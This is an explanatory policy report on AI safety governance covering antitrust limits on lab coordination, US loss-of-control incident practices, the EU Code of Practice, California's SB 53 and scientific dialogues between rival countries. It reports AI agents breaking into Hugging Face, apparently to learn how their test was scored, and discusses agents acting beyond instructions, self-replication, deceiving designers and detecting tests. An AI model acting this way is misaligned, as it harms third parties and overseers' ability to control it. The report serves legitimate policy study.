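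The plaintiffs would have to persuade the court that the companies' statements amounted to a commitment. That is difficult because people who publicly support the same idea on the same day have not necessarily agreed to do anything, and it is unclear what each company had committed to. Although the case is weak, a company lawyer who reads it will probably advise executives to say less about one another's safety proposals, including in public, where everyone could have judged them.

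Amodei had foreseen some of this, writing that it would help if the government mediated talks between the companies, or at least issued "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by October AI companies had gone further, approaching Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

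### Whether to grant an exemption

Current and former antitrust officials were sceptical. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would keep smaller rivals out. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it. Stanley Woodward, who oversees the division now, offered to meet any frontier company with a concern.

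Guidance tells companies when the agencies will hold back from enforcement, and judges may find it persuasive, but unlike an antitrust exemption, it does not stop customers or state governments from suing. The plaintiffs in the September lawsuit were customers. Existing law gives joint research only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, written before the lawsuit, that the mere risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from plainly beneficial cooperation.

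In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a group of antitrust experts and printed their answers without names. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but wanted guidance, and several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a proposed plan. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that shut out competitors. Others doubted that Congress could write an exemption that would still make sense as the technology changed, or thought that the government should regulate frontier AI directly.

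One of the experts raised a harder legal point, citing the 1978 Supreme Court case *National Society of Professional Engineers*. The engineers' society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering endangers the public. The court rejected safety as a reason for suppressing competition. If the same reasoning applies to AI, an agency has little room to approve a pact that slows every company down, even if its members are sincere about safety.

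The case for an antitrust exemption for sharing threats is therefore weak. The Forum's members have shared jailbreaks under existing law since 2025, and updating the 2014 statement would settle most of the remaining doubts. A joint slowdown is different because guidance probably can't make it lawful. Congress would have to permit it or, better, set limits itself. If those limits applied to every developer, rivals wouldn't need to agree on a slowdown, and people who answer to voters would decide how fast development goes.

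Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning their own safety standards body, without government oversight, and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. One of the Chamber's experts thought that a standards body could work within current law. Much will depend on whether smaller developers can afford to meet the standards and are allowed to help write them.

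### Ten practices for incidents

A company that loses control of its own AI agents may have to tell the government, which is more embarrassing than disclosing a jailbreak it has found. On October 16, 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for such loss-of-control incidents, meant mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little human supervision. ExecutiveGov reports that the practices draw on existing rules for cyberattacks and on CAISSI's experience of testing frontier models.

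The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on its task or human oversight of it. Unlike an ordinary cyberattack, a control incident starts with the AI system itself. It need not involve hacking, and an agent could cause one by making an unauthorised payment or contacting outsiders without permission. A "control near-miss" is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

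"Uninstructed" excludes anything an attacker told the agent to do, for example through hidden text on a web page. This makes sense because a tricked agent needs a different fix from a disobedient one. But the distinction may be hard to apply in the first hours, when investigators know what an agent did but not why. An unscrupulous company could also blame an unknown attacker and treat the event as an ordinary security breach.

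The table shows whom the practices ask a company to inform, based on a law firm's summary in the National Law Review.

| Who hears | What the company tells them | How binding |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of affected systems, even if they were not the final target | That their systems were compromised, with timelines and transcripts for their responders | Recommended |
| CISA and law enforcement | Whatever existing law requires, such as cybersecurity incident reports | Required where a law applies |
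| CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center | Control incidents and near misses, above all what the agent did without permission and how the company explains it | Voluntary, after any required reports |
| Other developers, evaluators and infrastructure providers | Lessons learned | Recommended |
| The public | Information about the incident | When and where required |

The practices also ask companies to keep evidence, including the model's weights at the time of the incident, its logs and reasoning, and even the actions its safeguards blocked. Humans should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them. Before restarting, a company should replay the incident to see whether its new controls would have caught it.

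Reporting near misses remains voluntary, as the Forum had wanted. Whether companies will do it depends partly on who receives the reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* treats whether reports go to a regulator or another agency as one of the main design choices. American pilots, for example, can send confidential reports of close calls to NASA, which does not regulate them. CAISSI doesn't regulate AI companies either, which should help, but the NSA now decides which models count as covered frontier models, and developers may hesitate to report problems to the NSA. Companies also fear that a voluntary report could become public. Meserole asked Congress in June for clear rules on when that can happen.

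Legal advice may make companies even more cautious about sharing information. The law firm expects courts to use the voluntary practices as a benchmark for whether a company behaved reasonably. It therefore advises companies to consider having lawyers direct their investigations, which can keep the findings confidential. This is prudent for each client, but it would leave other developers with less to learn from.

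### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, three months before these practices existed, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI paused part of its training and work on its next model, according to Holland & Knight. Hugging Face is not a member of the Forum, so the Forum's agreement did not help it.

In August, METR gave other people outside OpenAI an independent account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and judged that they were mostly trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test. It could hardly have reached these findings without OpenAI's records of what the agents did and how they reasoned, so OpenAI must have shared a good deal. But METR could examine only what it received, and OpenAI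 was its main source.

In September, Amodei cited the episode as evidence that existing safeguards were insufficient. The first step of his plan was to place evaluators such as METR inside frontier companies, with access similar to an employee's. The White House accord that OpenAI and others signed later that month also relies partly on outside auditors.

On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information, but the researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026). Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR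 was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders cannot tell who is right about the facts. Companies need rules about which documents can be shared outside, even with evaluators they have invited in. But the researchers' warning that the affair has discouraged open disagreement could be true whichever side is right. Evaluators learn a lot from talking to staff, who know which records evaluators should ask for. If employees think talking to METR could get them fired, METR will see only what managers choose to hand over. Companies and evaluators could reduce this problem by agreeing in writing, before an investigation starts, which employees may talk freely and about what.

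Evaluators may also be drawn into enforcement. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a post by a critic of the large AI companies, reports that the FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over their disclosure and containment practices after a series of agent incidents. The FTC plans to compel testimony from executives and METR. On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, the Los Angeles Times reported that month. Both actions may bring out facts that the companies would not have volunteered, but they may also make other companies more reluctant to let evaluators in.

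### The cryptography findings

When OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, they reported them directly to the government. The NSA was the sensible place to go first because it could both judge the findings and warn other agencies. The findings also seem to fit the Forum's third category, since a model that can find such weaknesses has a dangerous hacking skill. The October practices did not apply because no agent had done anything its operators had not asked for.

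In its reply, the NSA asked both companies to pause the research and wanted them to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency, according to a New York Times report that Digg summarised in December. The companies instead said in their joint statement that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

If the two companies had agreed with each other to stop the research, they might have faced the same accusation as in the September lawsuit. A government request avoids that risk because each company can respond to it separately. Their joint statement is about restricting access to the findings and disclosing them carefully, which is much more like handling a security flaw than agreeing on the pace of research.

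The companies had volunteered the news, and the government responded by asking them to stop part of their work. A developer that expects such a response may wait longer before reporting. Both companies briefed the NSA before the request, so their openness is poor evidence of what other developers will do now.

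## Experts who helped write the rules: the EU Code of Practice and California's working group

When companies report dangers voluntarily, they decide what officials hear. A law can remove that choice, but few legislators know enough to specify alone what companies must test, report and publish. Between 2023 and 2025 the European Union, California and the US Senate brought in experts to help. In Europe the experts drafted the rules, in California they set out principles for a law, and in Washington they spoke to senators in private meetings.

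### A code to fill in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act came into force in 2024. Legislators had added its provisions on general-purpose models late in the negotiations and left them fairly vague, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). A code of practice was to supply the detail. Developers must obey the Act whether or not they sign the Code, but those that sign can show they comply by following it, while the others have to prove it some other way.

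The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees these models, appointed 13 independent experts to write the Code. It looked for expertise, a spread of countries and genders, and no financial interest in the outcome, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The experts ran four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright, which concern every developer, and three covered "systemic" risks, which under the Act only the most advanced models pose. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

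Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting online. The experts published a first draft on November 14, 2024, and gave participants two weeks to comment in writing. They received 354 survey responses on that draft and 336 on the second, published on December 19. The third draft followed in March 2025 and the final text on July 10. The European Commission counts more than 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops over the whole process.

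The European Commission called developers the "main addressees" of the Code and also invited them to separate workshops with the chairs in every round, starting on October 23, 2024.

### How discrimination became optional

It is usually hard to tell who caused a change between drafts, but one change can be traced through documents. In the second draft, the experts divided risks into two lists. Signatories would have to look for and reduce systemic risks, such as help with nuclear weapons or a loss of human oversight, but could choose whether to consider the "additional" risks. Large-scale illegal discrimination was on the compulsory list.

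Google and Microsoft wanted discrimination on the optional list, and said so in identical wording in confidential papers to EU governments. Two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying obtained the papers and described them in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. In the third draft, the experts moved discrimination to the optional list, so a developer would have to check for it only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of its model.

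The papers show what the companies wanted, but not that the experts gave way to them. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, and a simple program for sorting job applications can discriminate as badly as a frontier model. Careful drafters could have reached the companies' reading without being lobbied. But several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act disagreed, and wrote to the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, of their "grave concern", according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). By July 2026 the Commission was again listing threats to fundamental rights among the large-scale harms that developers of the most advanced models must address.

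The copyright rules also became weaker between drafts. The second draft would have made developers carry out "copyright due diligence" on data they got from others. Google and Microsoft objected that this would force them to prove their innocence. In the third draft, developers only had to make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". One participant from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had also resisted outside evaluation, but much less fiercely than the copyright rules.

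Companies also influenced the Code through their own safety frameworks. The second draft required signatories to adopt a safety and security framework much like the ones companies had promised in Seoul. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, notes that researchers had criticised the companies' frameworks as vague and hard to compare, and that the draft seemed to address those criticisms. Signatories would describe the steps by which a model could cause each harm, set risk levels on a scale shared between companies where possible, and estimate when their models might reach those levels. The experts seem to have taken the basic idea from industry and many of the stricter details from its critics.

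### The complaint about privileged access

In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and its German partner, LobbyControl, accused the Commission of giving big technology companies a structural advantage. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the reported guest list for the developers' workshops. About 350 other organisations, including campaigners, academics and small businesses, could not attend, and insiders said the promised minutes never reached them.

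These organisations attended the working groups and plenaries but could say little there. They submitted questions in advance through an app, where others voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. They could not unmute themselves or write comments, only react with emojis. The secretary general of the European Writers' Council never got a list of participants, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked people up afterwards to find allies. The experts held a workshop for civil society only after the third draft, when they said only minor changes were still possible. By then, Reporters Without Borders had left the process, complaining of "the exorbitant weight of industry", according to *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* (De La Feld, 2025).

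The two groups also looked at the consultants who helped the AI Office run the consultation. One of them, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024. Another, the think tank CEPS, counted Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. A professor of public management told the groups that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could still be a political problem.

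The Commission had not replied to the groups when they published, and in June they took their complaint to the European Ombudswoman, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). The Commission had earlier made points that could serve as a defence, namely that developers are the ones who must follow the Code, that the workshops were in addition to meetings open to everyone, and that the AI Office was keeping the discussions transparent. Google had the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society at all.

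The experts had good reason to meet developers separately. They needed to know which tests were feasible, and an engineer will not explain an unreleased model in front of hundreds of strangers and several rivals. That didn't justify withholding the minutes, since trade secrets could have been left out. Just before the drafting ended, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made a more serious charge. They wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that leading American companies had met privately with the Commission and were the only ones to see the latest version of the text. If so, nobody else could object to late changes. Both writers wanted a stricter Code, but Nemitz had been a senior official at the Commission until that year and knew how it worked.

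Companies had another advantage, because the Commission wanted their signatures. Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, five months before the text was final. In April, the American government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to object to the Code, Euronews (2025) reported. Nemitz and Oueslati pointed out that the Commission could have adopted a stricter version without any signatures and made it the official yardstick for everyone, but this would have meant a fight with Washington.

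### Who signed, and the first requests

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta did not sign, and no Chinese developer is on the list. Mistral signed even though it never published the safety framework it had promised in Seoul. It evidently found a voluntary code backed by law more appealing than a promise with no legal backing.

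For the first year, the AI Office treated signatories that fell short of the code as acting in good faith. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In late August it sent its first formal requests for information. One set asked developers about security, monitoring after release and independent evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office.

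This is a much stronger channel than the voluntary ones, since a developer that gives a misleading answer risks a fine. But it still depends on the office knowing what to ask. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from "a company blog post", according to the Chinese business news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The Act already required developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, though the break-in may not have met its definition of one.

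The AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, and a panel of 60 independent experts supports its enforcement work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The panel can also alert the office to a dangerous model that falls below the AI Act's computing threshold.

### A veto and a working group

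Governor Gavin Newsom gave California's experts their task just after he vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, in September 2024. The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed safety protocols before training, the ability to shut a model down completely and an outside auditor, and they could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Newsom agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but objected that smaller models might prove just as dangerous and that the bill was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI.

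Newsom then asked three academics to prepare a report: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The writers they recruited came from the same three institutions, not from AI companies. They published a draft in March 2025 and invited comments through an online form. They received more than 60, with at least a quarter each from academia, business and civil society. The final version, dated June 17, summarizes the criticisms, including ones the writers did not accept. Some respondents, for instance, thought it unfair to compare AI developers with the tobacco industry, which had hidden what it knew about cancer.

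In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) offered eight principles under the motto "trust but verify" and took no position on any bill. They concentrated on getting information out of companies, and relied partly on an index that scores how much the main developers publish. Developers averaged 47 percent for openness about risks, 31 percent for openness about what they do to reduce them, and 15 percent for openness about how people use their models. The group concluded that companies should publish more and that outsiders should be able to check what they publish.

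### What SB 53 took from the report

Wiener used the report for a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) compared the bill with the report passage by passage and listed what legislators had cut that September "to address opposition concerns". Few documents record the influence of both expert advice and political opposition on a bill.

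| Working group's recommendation | What SB 53 requires | What legislators changed in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety practices and test results | Large developers publish a safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments with each new model | Assessments of models used only inside a company go confidentially to the state's emergency office |
| Independent assessment by outsiders | Developers explain whether and how they use outside assessors | Removed compulsory independent audits from 2030 |
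| Clear protection for whistleblowers | Protects employees who work on safety risks and report a serious danger, even a legal one | Removed contractors |
| Incident reports, compulsory for developers and voluntary for users, with a narrow definition at first | Developers report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk; the public may also report | Limited some categories to events that cause actual harm |
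| Thresholds that are easy to update and don't rest on company size or computing power alone | Covers models trained with over 10^26 calculations, with stricter duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue | Raised the revenue threshold from $100 million; replaced the attorney general's power to adjust it with yearly advice to legislators |

The law's incident reporting rules follow the report most closely, while its only remaining requirement on outside assessment is to describe it. Legislators dropped the audits, although the group had treated independent checks as the "verify" half of its motto. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The eight principles don't mention fines, so opponents had no expert advice to argue against on that point.

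The state's chamber of commerce and two technology associations also used the report against the bill, quoting its warning that thresholds based on company size could miss small developers of powerful models, as DeepSeek had shown. The revenue threshold does go against the group's advice, but legislators had just raised it to meet industry's objections, which took the bill further from the report. Anthropic supported SB 53 and wrote that the bill would formalise what Anthropic and other leading developers already did. It preferred the bill's disclosure rules to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

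Much of SB 53 would probably exist without the report. SB 1047 already contained whistleblower protection, outside audits and a plan for a public computing cluster, which SB 53 kept. Legislators in New York and Illinois were considering safety frameworks and yearly audits before the working group finished, as Bommasani and colleagues themselves mention. New York's legislature passed a similar bill in 2025, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and much higher fines. The companies had written safety frameworks before any of these bills.

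The report's main effect may have been political. Newsom had demanded evidence, so Wiener returned with a bill based on the conclusions of Newsom's own experts, which made a second veto awkward. The report also helped shift the debate from what developers must not release to what they must disclose, and more companies could accept disclosure rules. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm that advises technology companies, describes the law as adopting "key elements" of the report. That seems right, though many of those elements were already in circulation.

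### The Senate's closed forums

Two years earlier, the US Senate had gathered a more famous group of experts, but the effort produced much less. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and three colleagues from both parties held nine AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023. More than 60 senators attended the opening session, as did Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman, Bill Gates, trade union leaders, civil rights advocates and researchers. One of the researchers, Deborah Raji of Berkeley, later helped to write the California report.

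The organisers kept out the press and the public, and at the opening session senators could not question the guests directly. Supporters expected people to speak more frankly in private, which is the usual argument for the Chatham House Rule. Critics, including Senator Elizabeth Warren, replied that senators should question the heads of the richest companies in public. Schumer asked the guests whether government should have a role in regulating AI, and they all raised their hands, but they did not have to say what that role should be.

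In May 2024 the four senators published a roadmap. They called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-military AI research and asked Senate committees to consider laws on many subjects, from elections to copyright. They did not include a bill. Congress has not since passed a general law on frontier models. The closest is the Take It Down Act of 2025, a narrow law sponsored by two other senators that bans publishing intimate images without consent, including those made with AI.

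### Mandates and deadlines

The Code's experts had a mandate to write the text, and the AI Act set a deadline of May 2, 2025. They finished ten weeks late, but they couldn't delay for long because developers' duties began on August 2 with or without a code. California's working group had no power to draft a law, but the governor was waiting for its answer and a senator was ready to turn it into a bill. The group finished before the legislative session ended in September. The experts the Senate invited had no text to work on, no deadline and nobody in particular who had to act on their advice.

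Political conditions also mattered, alongside the mandate and the deadline. Democrats hold large majorities in California's legislature, whereas most bills in the US Senate need 60 of 100 votes. In Europe, the Act was already law when the experts started, so the hard political decision had been made. Experts seem to have had the most effect where politicians had already agreed to do something and needed help with the details. The Senate forums took place before any such agreement, and private talks with Zuckerberg were unlikely to produce one.

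A mandate also attracts lobbying. Companies had no reason to fight over the wording of the Senate roadmap, which bound nobody, but they fought hard over the Code because it would affect their costs. They had the most leverage near the deadline, when the Commission most wanted signatures. In California, the cuts came in the last two weeks of the session. Experts who hand over a text before the final bargaining have little say in what happens to it, and neither the Code's participants nor the working group had a formal right to object to late changes.

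From January 1, 2027, California's emergency office must send legislators a yearly anonymised summary of the incidents that developers report. By the same date, the state's technology department must advise on whether the definitions in SB 53 still cover the right models. In Brussels, the AI Office must review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027.

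## Unofficial meetings of scientists across rival countries

In Brussels and Sacramento, governments asked experts for advice that they could then turn into rules. Nobody can do this for two rival countries at once. Scientists from such countries sometimes meet without official status and tell their own governments what they heard. Diplomats call these meetings Track II dialogues, a term the American diplomat Joseph Montville introduced in 1981 to distinguish them from Track I, the official talks between governments.

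### Pugwash and the nuclear treaties

In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell issued a manifesto asking scientists to meet and assess the danger of nuclear weapons. Two years later, 22 scientists gathered in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. Seven came from the United States, three from the Soviet Union and one from China. Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist who grew up in the area, hosted and paid for the meeting. He was friendly with Soviet leaders and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. This embarrassed American participants, so the organisers looked for other funding.

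In most later dialogues, a think tank, university or foundation still chooses the guests, raises the money and finds a partner institution in the rival country. Scott Singer, who helped write California's report, also convenes Track II dialogues, according to his Carnegie Endowment biography.

Participants speak for themselves, not for an employer or a government, so a minister can adopt or disown their ideas depending on how the ideas are received. This independence is only partial. Soviet scientists, for example, needed the state's approval to attend Pugwash meetings, and Americans listened to them partly for that reason.

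If participants want to publish a joint statement, the hosts usually bring a draft, and the participants argue over the wording until enough of them will sign. Translation can cause trouble because some languages, such as Chinese, use the same word (*anquan*) for both "safety" and "security". The signatories take the text home and brief a science adviser, a ministry or occasionally a head of government, but nobody in government has to reply.

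Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995 with Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who had helped found it. Its admirers credit it with a part in several arms control treaties, and historians can show that some ideas passed through its meetings. In one of the best-documented cases, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962 proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", to detect underground nuclear tests with fewer visits by foreign inspectors. In December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered President Kennedy three such stations on Soviet soil. But the two governments could not agree on the number of inspections, and the treaty they signed in 1963 did not cover underground tests.

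The 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles is a more impressive case but harder to prove. From 1964, American scientists at Pugwash meetings argued that such defences would drive the other side to build more missiles. The Soviet Union signed the treaty although its premier, Alexei Kosygin, had rejected this argument when the US defence secretary put it to him in 1967. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista drew on Soviet sources and interviews to argue that contacts between scientists had helped change minds in Moscow. But American officials were making the same argument through official channels, and the Soviet defences were expensive and of doubtful use. Archives rarely show what a leader would have done without a scientist's letter.

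### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The closest equivalent for AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Its four founders are Yoshua Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, organises the meetings with a local partner. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted the fifth and latest meeting at the Royal Society in London from April 17 to 19, 2026, according to Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (2026).

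| Meeting | Date | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | October 2023 | Compulsory registration of the most capable models; developers to spend a third of their AI research budget on safety |
| Beijing | March 2024 | Five red lines that no AI system should cross |
| Venice | September 2024 | Emergency preparations; developers to show their own governments that models will not cross the red lines |
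| Shanghai | July 2025 | Safety assurances from developers; red lines that others can verify |
| London | April 2026 | Joint defence against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The Beijing statement is the most specific and sets five red lines. It says no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. It also says no system should unduly increase its own power, substantially help people make weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself. The fifth red line forbids systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they could cross the other four.

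An unofficial meeting cannot appoint anyone to decide whether a system has crossed a line. In Venice the scientists tried to fill this gap. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, they wanted an international body to coordinate national safety authorities, and suggested that countries could open their markets only to developers that meet global standards. (Noema belongs to the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the meeting.)

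If any official document drew on these ideas, it is most likely the ministerial statement from the Seoul summit, two months after the Beijing meeting. Among the abilities that could pose severe risks, ministers listed "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission", which is close to the first red line. The ministers could have got the idea from the Beijing meeting, but model testers, including the group that became METR, had been writing about autonomous replication since 2023. It could also have come through Bengio, who signed the Beijing statement while he was preparing his scientific report for Seoul. China attended the ministerial meeting but did not join the statement, so the similar wording does not show that the dialogue brought the two rival governments closer.

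In the London statement, the scientists warned that, on current trends, non-state groups with limited technical skill could acquire some state-level methods of cyberattack within a year. Outsiders can check this prediction in spring 2027.

### Singapore's research priorities

The International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, part of the Singapore Conference on AI, is more official, because Singapore's government convenes it and staff from its technology regulator help run the secretariat. More than 100 people from universities, companies and governments attended the first meeting on April 26, 2025, according to Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). They came from 11 countries, according to the hosts' article *Strengthening global AI Safety*.

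The participants did not try to agree on rules. They discussed which technical problems most needed research, and the organisers turned the results into a document, published in May 2025, on which they continued to invite comments. The 2025 Consensus sorted the problems into three areas:

- **Risk assessment** covers ways to measure what a model can do and what harm might follow. Developers and governments need these measurements before they decide whether to release it.
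- **Development** covers ways to specify what a system should do, build it accordingly and verify the result.
- **Control** covers ways to monitor a system after release and intervene when it misbehaves.

The second meeting, on May 18 and 19, 2026, led to an updated report in July. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It adds societal resilience as a fourth research area because misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough. This area includes faster repair of software flaws in critical infrastructure and screening of commercial orders for synthetic DNA. Another new priority is to find tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, such as giving an agent only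 the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

The list of contributors shows how wide the exchange has become. It includes staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and of the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. It also includes the UK's AISI, the EU's AI Office, India's technology ministry, the Japanese and Korean safety institutes, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under a Chinese ministry. No US government body is on the list, although Americans from companies, universities and think tanks are.

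Rivals can agree on a research agenda more easily than on red lines because an agenda does not require anyone to stop doing anything, which also limits its value. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. On child safety, they see the main obstacle as getting known safeguards standardised and adopted. A fair test of the Consensus would be whether funders changed what they paid for after 2025, but nobody seems to have published this comparison.

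### Objections and replies

Critics say that these meetings bring together people who already agree, and the overlap in membership supports them. All four founders of the International Dialogues sit on Singapore's 14-member steering committee, and Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, so the three projects' conclusions are not independent. A policymaker in Washington may still learn something from hearing that eminent Chinese scientists worry about the same dangers, though this doesn't show how common the worry is among Chinese researchers or officials. Inviting more scientists who consider these dangers far-fetched would make any agreement more informative.

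A second complaint is that the scientists have little contact with decision-makers, though this seems truer of the Americans than of the Chinese. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, a member of the Singapore steering committee, has chaired the Chinese government's expert committee on AI governance. Another member directs the Shanghai AI Lab, which has state backing. Evangelista found that a few well-placed scientists could have great influence in the centralised Soviet system, but only while the leadership chose to listen. The same may be true in China. Scientists in the United States have more ways to influence policy, through Congress, agencies and the press, but must compete with many other people for attention.

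Companies and governments could also use the meetings to excuse delay. A developer can send a researcher to Singapore at almost no cost and cite the trip as evidence that it takes safety seriously. The 2023 proposal to spend a third of research budgets on safety has had little visible effect, and no leading developer has announced that it spends that much. Defenders of dialogue can answer that unofficial meetings leave legislators free to act. Both points are fair, which is a reason to prefer statements with numbers and dates, like the one-third proposal, because outsiders can see when nobody has followed them.

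The hardest objection to these meetings is that participants could pass on dangerous know-how. A method for testing whether a model can hack, for example, also shows what a skilled attacker would want it to do. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), written partly by people from the Safe AI Forum, considers whether cooperation in each area would advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival a chance to do harm. It concludes that shared protocols and ways of verifying AI agreements look suitable for cooperation. Casper and Mindermann likewise see a common interest in research on managing risks, at least outside sensitive intellectual property. Statements about red lines reveal almost nothing that a rival could use. The risk is higher when participants discuss how a particular company's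 tests work, but they would also learn the most from one another in those discussions.

### Official talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University had been running an unofficial, or Track II, dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, which may have helped bring about the agreement. But neither leader would want to hand over nuclear command to AI, so they might well have agreed without the dialogue.

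Talks resumed under President Trump in September 2026, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the talks. Later that month, at a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They also formally established what the White House calls the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, according to *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) in The Korea Times.

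In November Bessent told an American audience that he also expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik. Secretary of State Marco Rubio's plans sounded less advanced. IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* quotes him on the same day describing technical-level talks with nothing to announce.

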